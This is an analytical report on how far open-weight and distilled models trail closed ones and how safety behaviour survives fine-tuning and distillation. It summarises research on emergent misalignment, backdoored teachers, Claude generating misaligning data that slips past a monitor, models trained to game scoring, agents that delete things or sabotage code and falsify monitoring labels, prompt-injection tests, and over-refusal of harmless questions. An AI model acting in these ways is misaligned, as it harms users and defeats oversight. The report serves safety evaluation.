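The measures give widely different results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The first two rows below come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis index. The others come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model on cyberattack tasks.

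| Measure | Closed model used for comparison | GLM-5.2's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Index points | Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026 | 9 points (51 against 60) |
| Months, by index score | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Months, on narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Months, on long cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 7 months |

A minister could truthfully announce that GLM-5.2 was three months behind, even though it was seven months behind on the work that matters. GLM-5.2 trailed by 9 points but only 3.4 months because the leaders had improved so quickly since GPT-5.4. If they had improved half as fast over those months, the lag in months would have been the same and the gap in points would have been half as large.

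Seven months is also a long time in this field. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind the leader can complete cyber tasks only about a third as long.

The same index suggests that K2-Horizon lagged closed models by roughly six months or more. GPT-5.4 had reached at least 51 by March 2026, while K2-Horizon, which scored 47, came out in September. This estimate assumes that small revisions to the index made little difference.

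### How far open-weight models trail

The most careful general estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier comes from the research group Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index and looked for the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

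"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, which was still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

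More recent estimates cover particular skills:

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
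| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The last two figures are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month, but the October 2025 figure was an average over almost three years. AISI found that the gap had shrunk in cyber work, from 6 to 10 months in its earlier internal tests. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary for late 2026, with the higher end more likely for long or unfamiliar tasks.

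These figures describe the best open-weight models. A developer that trains on those models' outputs will usually be further behind, since it has to wait for their release and then do the training. K2-Horizon scored 4 points below GLM-5.2, which was already about three months old.

### Models the leaders have not released

All these comparisons cover only models that testers can access. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, because closed labs sometimes withhold their strongest models when release would be unsafe, unprofitable or helpful to rivals. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 that scored 62, for instance, was available only to Meta's partners in a limited preview.

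Followers have unreleased models too, so the error in a lag measured from release dates is the difference between the leader's release delay and the follower's. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own after one month, a public lag of five months means a real lag of eight. A follower that wants publicity has good reason to release quickly, while a leader with a dangerous or commercially valuable model may wait.

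The hidden part of the gap also matters more as AI does more of the research, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outsiders can't measure the effect from benchmark scores.

### Known tests and new work

A model trained on another's outputs might learn to do well on familiar kinds of question without acquiring the ability those questions are meant to test. Public benchmarks increase this risk, because developers know what the questions look like and can generate similar practice material. This can happen without cheating. For example, K2-Horizon's fine-tuning included sessions in the format of Terminal-Bench, which taught it useful habits but also prepared it for that benchmark.

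There is some evidence that open-weight models do worse relative to closed models on less familiar tests. Epoch AI notes that they tend to score lower on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may tune more aggressively for public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) judges from experience that closed models have usually been more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 was also weaker on long cyber exercises, and the distilled models that Guha and colleagues tested struggled with reworded puzzles.

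IFM has supplied a useful test of its own. MathErrataBench, described in *K2-Horizon*, gives a model 200 mathematics preprints and counts how many of 717 known problems it finds, most of them taken from corrections the authors later made. IFM had not trained K2-Horizon for the task, and this time it included the leaders:

| Model | Weights | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 77.4% |
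| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 53.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (medium effort) | closed | 51.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 51.5% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 48.8% |
| K2-Horizon | open | 35.7% |

K2-Horizon found fewer than half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra. Some of Astra's advantage comes from the scoring, which doesn't penalise false alarms. Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the others reported between 2 and 7. Even so, K2-Horizon looks further from the frontier here than on Toolathlon.

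But the same table suggests that distilled models may be good at more than tests. American officials accuse the makers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 of distilling American models, and both models came close to the two Claude models on an unfamiliar task. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) likewise judged the two models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

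None of this isolates the effect of distillation, because open-weight models also differ from closed ones in size, data and the amount of reinforcement learning, and any of these could explain a weaker result on new work. A developer can test its model more directly by collecting a few hundred tasks from its own ministries or companies, keeping them off the internet, and running its model and the leading closed ones on them under the same conditions. If its model trails by much more on those tasks than on public benchmarks, the public scores overstate how close it is to the frontier.

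## Safety work on borrowed and distilled models

A developer that starts from someone else's weights or outputs still has most of the safety work to do. Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so a downloaded model can retain it. The provider's other safeguards run on its own servers and don't come with the download. These include filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that detects accounts asking for help with an attack.

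| Route | What the developer inherits | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a post-trained open-weight model | The original refusals, until more training weakens them | Retest after every stage and repair the damage |
| Adapting a raw base model | Knowledge, some of it dangerous, and few refusals | All the safety training |
| Training on a teacher's outputs | Some of the teacher's caution or lack of it | Test the teacher as well as the student, and add refusal examples |
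| Pre-training on synthetic text | Habits and errors in the teachers' text | All the safety training, with the chance to remove dangerous subjects first |

Whichever route it takes, a developer that runs the model as a service must build its own filters and monitoring. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without those safeguards. Researchers hired from frontier labs may know how to build them, but they can't bring their former employers' systems with them.

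### What further training does to refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning easily undoes refusal training. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any request. Harmless data also weakened refusals. After the team trained a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

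Qi and others later offered the explanation that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I can't help with that". If the model gets past that opening, it continues much as it would have without safety training. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes a helpful opening more likely for every request, including harmful ones.

The usual remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data. A few hundred can restore much of the model's caution, but too many make it refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer dealt with both problems. In each round, the team trained a model, searched for prompts that made it give harmful help or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the next round's data. A model wrote the good answers after reading the developer's safety policy.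 The team then removed the policy from the training examples so that the new model had to learn the reasoning instead of relying on the policy's text. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of that stage's fine-tuning data, but the right ones are hard to find.

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause what researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 they found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Training on subtly wrong advice had slightly more of this effect than training on obviously wrong advice, and training on good advice had none.

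The stability of the effect is less clear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length. With lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model. A developer should therefore be wary of a quick fix that it has checked on only one kind of prompt.

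### What distilled answers carry over

Teacher models can pass on their attitude to harm along with their skills. *Imprinting* (2026) measured this with two families of teachers, each with three versions, one unmodified, one that avoided harm and one that accepted it. Three student models learned from each family on tasks resembling an academic knowledge test. With teachers based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, all three students moved towards their teacher's attitude, whether it was avoiding harm or accepting it. The effect was weaker and less regular with teachers based on a Mistral model. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, also passed on the attitude.

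A general attitude seems to transfer more easily than a rule for particular situations. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. When the trigger appeared, the teachers almost always refused. Students trained on the teachers' written answers picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' full token probabilities could pick up much more.

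Like that backdoor, ordinary refusals appear only in response to a trigger, in this case a harmful request. A collection of mathematics solutions contains few such requests, so a student model trained on it has little chance to learn how its teacher handles them. Developers that want the student to learn the teacher's refusals should ask the teacher harmful questions and include the good answers in the training data.

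K2 Think may have picked up its refusals from distilled data. IFM started from a raw Qwen base model and trained it for reasoning, yet the model scored 0.83 out of 1 for refusing high-risk content in IFM's 2025 report. The general chat in the distilled dataset is a likely source of those refusals. The model scored only 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection in the same report.

Agents can also pick up unsafe behavior through distillation. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from a teacher that tended to delete things. When teacher and student each had 8 billion parameters, the students showed this tendency 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the baseline. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 22.8% and 6.6%. Repeated runs of the 8-billion-parameter experiment ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so a clean result from one training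 run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that student models disproportionately inherit their teachers' errors, and more so the more heavily training relies on the teacher. It recommends checking the teacher for errors before distillation. Developers often skip such checks. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distilled models test whether the student kept the teacher's capabilities but leave out its safety properties.

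### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can even pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student then tended to name the same animal as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which the student chose cats.

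The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. To see why, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. It answers number questions with a + b, and b alone sets its preference for owls. A developer gives the teacher a preference for owls by raising b to 1, which also changes its number answers from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the same zeros then learns to answer 1, and ordinary training raises both of its parameters equally, to 0.5 each. The student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training never mentioned owls.

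A student from another model family might answer number questions with a + c, so it could learn the same numbers without changing b. The same principle applies to real models, which have billions of parameters. A small change to a shared base affects many outputs at once, and a student that copies some of those outputs moves towards the whole change.

K2 Think was exposed to this risk because AM-Thinking-v1, the model that wrote its fine-tuning answers, had started from the same Qwen2.5-32B base. There is no sign that a harmful trait passed between them, but reading the answers would not have ruled that out. K2-Horizon is much safer in this respect because IFM started it from random parameters, so it does not share its starting parameters with any of its outside teachers.

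Shared parameters may not fully explain how the deletion habit passes between models. It also passed between models of different sizes, which can't have identical parameters, though the increase was smaller, at 13 to 15 percentage points. Agent sessions contain much more information than lists of numbers and may include visible traces of the habit.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, large developers that train all the parameters have less reason to worry about it. The original GPT results can't show whether it does, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

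Testing a student model only for a suspected trait may also miss changes in related traits. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with one trait can strengthen related traits in its student.

### Training data that passes screening

Developers use programs or models to screen training data for harmful examples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this screening is. They told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to Anthropic's own, and let it practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

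The experiment produced text that looks harmless and still teaches bad behaviour. The game was deliberately one-sided, and a teacher model that writes coding sessions for a fast follower isn't being used to evade a monitor, but similar text could turn up in a large dataset by accident. IFM's filters would probably miss it, because they mostly check for formatting errors and loops.

Checking each dataset separately can also miss traits that a student model learns only when datasets are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to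 none that didn't.

They explain that the first dataset contains only number tasks from Michael, so the student could associate German with either the task or the name, and it learns the association with the task. It therefore doesn't answer later questions about other subjects in German. The added lists are the same kind of task without German, so the task no longer predicts German, and the student associates German with Michael instead.

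Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect with misbehaviour. They trained a model on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work is scored, each under a system prompt that asked for this. When the model was trained on those examples alone, it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before training. When four fifths of the data were clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate under the gaming prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt did not rise, so a standard test would have missed the increase.

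Followers are especially exposed because they combine many sources. IFM took fine-tuning examples from 30 public datasets as well as its own pipelines. Examples from one source often share an accidental feature, like the /workspace folder in K2-Horizon's coding sessions, and that feature could have the same role as "Michael". To check for this, a developer has to train a model on the final mixture and test it with the features peculiar to each source, because approving the datasets one at a time can't rule the problem out.

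### K2-Horizon as a chatbot

IFM's safety evaluation in *K2-Horizon* is unusually detailed. Every model in the family answered the same 16,458 prompts, drawn from 88 English-language safety tests. The flagship scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests, higher than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even the 0.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.873. In multi-turn conversations, the flagship scored 0.970, slightly below Kimi K3's 0.975.

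Its average over all the tests was 0.901, exactly the same as for its predecessor, K2-V2, but the two models have different faults:

| Area | K2-Horizon | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.800 | 0.637 |

K2-Horizon is more useful and somewhat easier to attack. It still refused about half of the harmless questions in the two hardest sets. It scored 0.76 on refusing to help with cyberattacks and just over 0.7 on resisting attempts to extract or override its hidden instructions.

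IFM also wrote tests about the UAE. K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests about the country's institutions and public figures, against 96.0% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. IFM suggests that the Chinese models don't recognise some of these requests as harmful. But the subjects include government bodies and the royal family, and a refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals protect people from harm or the government from criticism. A separate test using leading questions partly addresses this. K2-Horizon declined 12% of them and gave fully neutral answers to 71%, while K2-V2 declined 29.5%.

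### K2-Horizon as an agent

The flagship did much worse when it could act. IFM gave it a browser, files and a command line in a sealed environment, along with 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones. In some of the malicious tasks the user asked for harm directly. In others the user's request was innocent, but a web page, file or tool contained hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In a third group, the user worked towards harm in small steps. All figures are percentages:

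| Result | Tasks | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully refused, direct request | 194 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Fully refused, prompt injection | 40 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Fully refused, small steps | 20 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Fully refused, all malicious tasks | 254 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| Gave no usable harmful help, all malicious tasks | 254 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
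| Completed a harmless task | 57 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

The 2.5% means K2-Horizon fully refused one of the 40 injection tasks, and it did substantial or complete harm in 55% of them. Each model tried each task only once, so the difference between one refusal and the six from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be chance. IFM also warns against ranking the models by the small-steps tasks, because the choice of model had little effect on those results.

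IFM concluded that K2-Horizon recognises alarming vocabulary better than it recognises dangerous actions. The model refused 84.3% of direct requests in the general category, where people usually state the harm in words. It refused 23.1% of requests to run malicious code, a test that every model did badly on, and 30.0% of malicious tasks involving files, where GLM-5.2 refused 85.0%. The conclusion also fits the chat results, since a model that reacts to vocabulary will refuse a harmless question about poison.

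IFM considers the three largest models suitable for chat if the operator adds safeguards and tests the models for that use. For agents, it advises having a person approve consequential actions and tightly limiting access to files and code. It does not support unattended use of a model of any size. However, IFM built the flagship mainly for agent work, and anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the advice.

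### Whether the weakness came from the teachers

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 wrote most of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning data. On the measure IFM considers most important, whether a model gave any usable help with a malicious task, K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one task out of 254. Kimi K3 did somewhat better, and GLM-5.2, which IFM did not list as a main teacher, did best. This result is consistent with K2-Horizon having learned from its teachers how readily to carry out instructions, and *Imprinting* shows that a student model can learn this.

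But models can have similar scores for other reasons. IFM used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for search, office work, tools, science and following instructions, but none for safety. Only about 1% of the examples it took from public fine-tuning datasets came from safety collections. Training any model this way might produce an agent that complies with harmful requests, regardless of which model was the teacher. IFM omitted the fine-tuning stage for the 0.9-billion-parameter model, which refused none of the requests to run malicious code, although it may simply be too small to recognise them. K2-Horizon also resisted jailbreaks in chat clearly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it did not copy that teacher in everything.

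Outsiders can investigate this with IFM's published checkpoints. They could first run the same 254 tasks on the flagship before and after fine-tuning. If the refusals disappeared only during fine-tuning, the data used in that stage would be the likely cause. To separate the teachers' influence from that of agent data in general, a team could fine-tune two copies of the earlier checkpoint, one on DeepSeek's sessions and the other on GLM-5.2's attempts at the same tasks. The team could also check whether K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fail the same tasks. If their failures were unrelated, they would both fail about 17% of them. A higher figure would need comparison with other models, since some tasks are too hard for any model.

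### Dangerous knowledge and deception

IFM left several subjects out of the evaluation, including deception, persuasion and whether the model gives real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Refusal scores can't make up for these omissions, because anyone can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model. The most important question is how much the model could help someone who had already done that.

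K2-Horizon's weak results in research-level science make a severe danger less likely, but its training data gives some reason to check. The data includes almost 373,000 practice dialogues about chemical reactions, some on how to plan a synthesis. The dialogues come from a public database and are useful for ordinary chemistry.

Developers that pre-train their own models, unlike those that adapt existing ones, can leave dangerous subjects out of the pre-training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general ability and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Anthropic has since studied a way to confine such knowledge to separate parts of a model that the developer can switch off. A follower that trains on synthetic text would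 have to filter its teacher models' output as well as web text.

### What Gulf developers have promised

G42 and TII were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess severe risks before and during training, to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and to stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish a framework explaining this by the next summit, in February 2025.

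G42 published one that month. It begins with two dangers, biological threats and offensive cyber operations, and requires stronger measures for more capable models. G42 must restrict deployment if it can't achieve the necessary protection, and pause further development if it can't secure the model well enough. That security requirement would be hard to reconcile with open weights at the higher levels, because anyone could download the model.

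METR's 2025 survey of the twelve companies with such frameworks did not include TII, which does publish its weights, or Zhipu, another signatory, whose GLM-5.2 was the safest agent in IFM's tests. A company can evidently make a comparatively safe model without publishing a framework, but outsiders then don't know what would make it hold back a release.

The promises made in Seoul don't cover the region's most ambitious open project, because IFM belongs to a university that did not sign them. Humain did not sign either, because it did not exist yet. G42 helped IFM build K2 Think V2, so it is unclear whose rules apply to joint work. K2-Horizon's evaluation covers refusals of cyberattack requests but not biological risk, the first subject in G42's framework.

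### Whether followers skip safety work

A developer trying to catch up may assign its few skilled people to capability work and treat safety as a final check. IFM partly fits this description. Its report places the safety check after training, and its list of contributors has no safety team. The technical report with the results came out about two months after the weights, so the first people to deploy the model did not have them.

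Developers that borrow architectures can also borrow safety methods. IFM ran a large safety evaluation and published results that make its flagship look bad, and it didn't need to invent most of the methods. The chat tests came from 65 existing datasets, the agent tasks came from five existing benchmarks, and OpenAI models did much of the grading.

These developers can increasingly borrow methods for fixing safety failures too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and mostly preserved general ability. Anthropic published the software for others to use on their own models. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real misbehaviour and that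 the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning. A developer that trains agents, as IFM does, would have to check that itself.

IFM's supporters can also argue that complete openness lets anyone test the checkpoints and find what IFM missed. The released data is less helpful because it leaves out the fine-tuning examples, which probably did most to shape the agent's behaviour. Reading examples also wouldn't expose a trait like those in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. And an outsider who finds a serious fault can't recall the copies already in use. Openness therefore works well for improving the next model, but it is a poor substitute for testing this one before release.

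### Tests before release

A follower should set a pass mark for each of these tests in advance and name someone who can stop the release if the model fails.

1. **Refusals at every stage.** Put the same harmful and harmless requests to the starting model, each teacher and each major checkpoint. Investigate any stage that makes the model much more compliant or much more likely to refuse harmless requests.
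2. **Attackers who adapt.** Have people or AI agents change their attacks in response to the model's answers. IFM used fixed prompts and warns that its scores are probably optimistic as a result.
3. **Agents with real tools.** Test direct requests, prompt injection and gradual escalation with the permissions the product will have, and run each task several times.
4. **Dangerous capability without refusals.** Train a private copy to comply with everything, then have qualified outside testers measure how much it helps with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. For open weights, this result should decide the release.
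5. **Deception and sabotage.** Include the behaviours that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found in several developers' frontier models, such as sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems.
6. **The final data mixture.** Test a model trained on the whole mixture, with and without the names, system prompts and folder paths peculiar to each source. Cover a wide range of behaviour, and not only the faults its teachers are known to have.
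7. **Every language and version on offer.** Repeat the tests in Arabic, including the main dialects, and on compressed copies of the model. IFM released 23 compressed builds of K2-Horizon.
8. **The complete service.** Attack the filters and monitoring together with the model, and rehearse what staff will do when someone gets through.

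## How far these routes spread frontier capability

A follower that tests its models carefully is still one more organisation that can build them, run them and give them away. Governments worry about the number of such organisations as well as the conduct of each, usually because of an argument like this:

1. The leading labs' advances get out, through downloadable weights, model outputs and people who change jobs.
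2. A developer with enough chips can absorb what gets out.
3. Therefore more organisations reach frontier-level capability soon after the first one does.

### What gets out of the leading labs

Releasing model weights spreads capability fastest, but the leading closed labs don't release theirs. The strongest downloadable models come from followers such as Moonshot and Zhipu, so a leader's advance reaches the public in downloadable form only if one of them copies it or works it out independently. SCSP lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to Claude Fable 5 at 163. It remains unclear how much of K3's score came from American models, but for anyone worried about dangerous abilities spreading, it matters little whether Moonshot copied an ability or developed it independently.

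Followers get the leaders' existing capabilities sooner than they get the methods for producing the next ones. Open weights contain little information about how a developer made them, and the knowledge that people take to new jobs soon goes out of date.

### Whether chips are enough to absorb it

Using downloaded weights takes almost no skill by comparison. A company with suitable servers has the model's abilities the day it is released. The harder routes also need skilled people. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn that plentiful compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are difficult to engineer.

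Experience in the Gulf supports the warning. IFM turned other developers' outputs into a good agent, but it already had an established team. Humain has approval for far more chips than K2-Horizon needed but has released nothing comparable. One success is weak evidence that a company can do the same by buying chips. AI agents may reduce the need for experienced staff, since even open agents did nearly as well as the best experts in TasteVal's small experiments.

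### A fixed level and a moving frontier

"Frontier-level" in the argument's conclusion could mean the level the leaders had reached when the follower began, or the level they have reached by the time it finishes. Pilz and colleagues' model helps to separate the two. It treats performance, p, as the result of two conversions:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Over time, a dollar spent on training compute buys more arithmetic operations, and a given number of operations yields better performance. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

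Pilz and colleagues report that in image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, and hardware doubled the operations per dollar about every two years. Together, these gains mean a dollar buys about 3.6 times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 22 months. By then the leader would have advanced too, even without spending more. Language models may improve at a different rate. Leaders also widen the gap by raising their budgets and keeping some methods secret.

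Developers can get a capable model much sooner by downloading one, because they only have to wait for someone to release the weights, not for training to get cheaper. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, and once they are released, anyone can use them without paying to train them. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible.

The argument therefore holds for reaching a fixed level of capability. It is much weaker for catching the leaders, because closed models had passed K2-Horizon's level about six months before K2-Horizon reached it.

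Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Whether the frontier or a fixed capability matters depends on the danger. A novice who wants to attack a power grid needs a model that is good enough, and a better model elsewhere does not make it less useful. But in a contest between two armies or two trading firms, a small lead may decide the outcome.

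### Time to adapt

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability. Society can use this time to prepare, for example by training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Delaying the release of new capabilities lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting does too, because preparations can begin before the capability arrives.

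Four to seven months is a short buffer. A software company might fix a vulnerability in that time, but an electricity company can hardly replace its control systems. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short and that several threats could arrive together. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner does not apply the argument to the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

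Defenders have better models than attackers for a while. Pilz and colleagues suggest using these models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling AI development and diffusion gets harder as developers multiply, and that it obstructs good uses along with bad ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training AI models, but not for copying a file of weights.

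The first public release of a capability ends its buffer. A follower that releases a model weaker than the best one already online doesn't shorten the buffer, which is the main reason to doubt that one more follower matters.

### What another follower adds

Someone planning a cyberattack could already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, both stronger than K2-Horizon. IFM's work mostly benefits IFM and any developer that copies it.

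IFM has become less dependent on its suppliers and could still pre-train new models if Chinese labs stopped releasing weights. The world would also have another source of weights, one that neither the US nor the Chinese government controls.

A developer with a large cluster can also run far more copies than an ordinary downloader. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second and the chips run at 10% of their theoretical speed. One server of eight H200s could then run about 340 agents based on K2-Horizon's flagship. The US approved 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, and either company's allotment could run about 3.7 million agents. Both agent counts are too high because agents also use compute to read, but the ratio between them is about right. Anyone can rent some of this capacity, but a cloud company can watch its customers and cut them off, which it can't do to a state that owns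 its chips.

Private modification works similarly. Removing a model's refusals costs very little, so one more follower able to do it changes nothing. But a developer with thousands of chips could also teach a downloaded model new skills, by putting it through millions of practice attacks on simulated networks, and tell nobody. This is one way that already-released weights might suddenly become more dangerous. No Gulf developer is known to have done this.

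Published recipes make it easier for other developers to follow. IFM released 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories under permissive licences. *K2-Horizon* describes this as "a complete, transparent recipe for reproducing frontier models at various sizes", though "frontier" is a generous description of the models. A newcomer can see which settings failed, and doesn't need to generate trillions of tokens again or write its own reinforcement learning software. It would still have to regenerate the mid-training and post-training data, and it would need chips and capable engineers.

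### How much risk that is

There are reasons to think the added risk is small. Several models already online are stronger than K2-Horizon, so its release gives attackers almost no new ability. Its openness also helps safety researchers, who can study its checkpoints. And Gulf developers rely on American chips, which gives them a reason to avoid a scandal.

The argument that an additional developer makes more than a small difference concerns the longer term. Pilz and colleagues expect coordination to get harder as more developers become able to build dangerous models. Suppose ten developers can each build one, and each independently has a 95% chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With an eleventh developer it falls to 57%, and with twenty it would be 36%. Real developers' decisions may agree more than this example assumes, because they see the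 same evidence and often face the same political pressure. But even one release would make a dangerous model available to others, and nobody could reverse it.

Governments may also misuse AI themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner described the UAE as an autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. Such a state can download a model for surveillance instead of training one, so most of the extra power would come from having enough chips to run the model on a whole population.

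For now, the first case is more convincing about K2-Horizon's weights, and the second about the capacity that produced them. That capacity would matter most if China restricted its open releases, because a Gulf developer could then undo the effect of the restriction by publishing its own models.

### K2-Horizon and the EU's compute threshold

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights.

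The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what goes into the total. Compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic data counts if the data is private, including compute for examples it throws away. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, and neither does the compute that went into training the teacher. For K2-Horizon's flagship, the result is roughly:

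| Work | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Mid-training | 2.7 × 10²³ | yes |
| Fine-tuning | 4.7 × 10²² | yes |
| Generating the unreleased fine-tuning data, if Kimi K3 wrote all of it | 7 × 10²² | yes |
| Generating the published pre-training data | at least 1.3 × 10²³ | no |
| Training Kimi K3 and the other teachers | unknown, probably far more | no |

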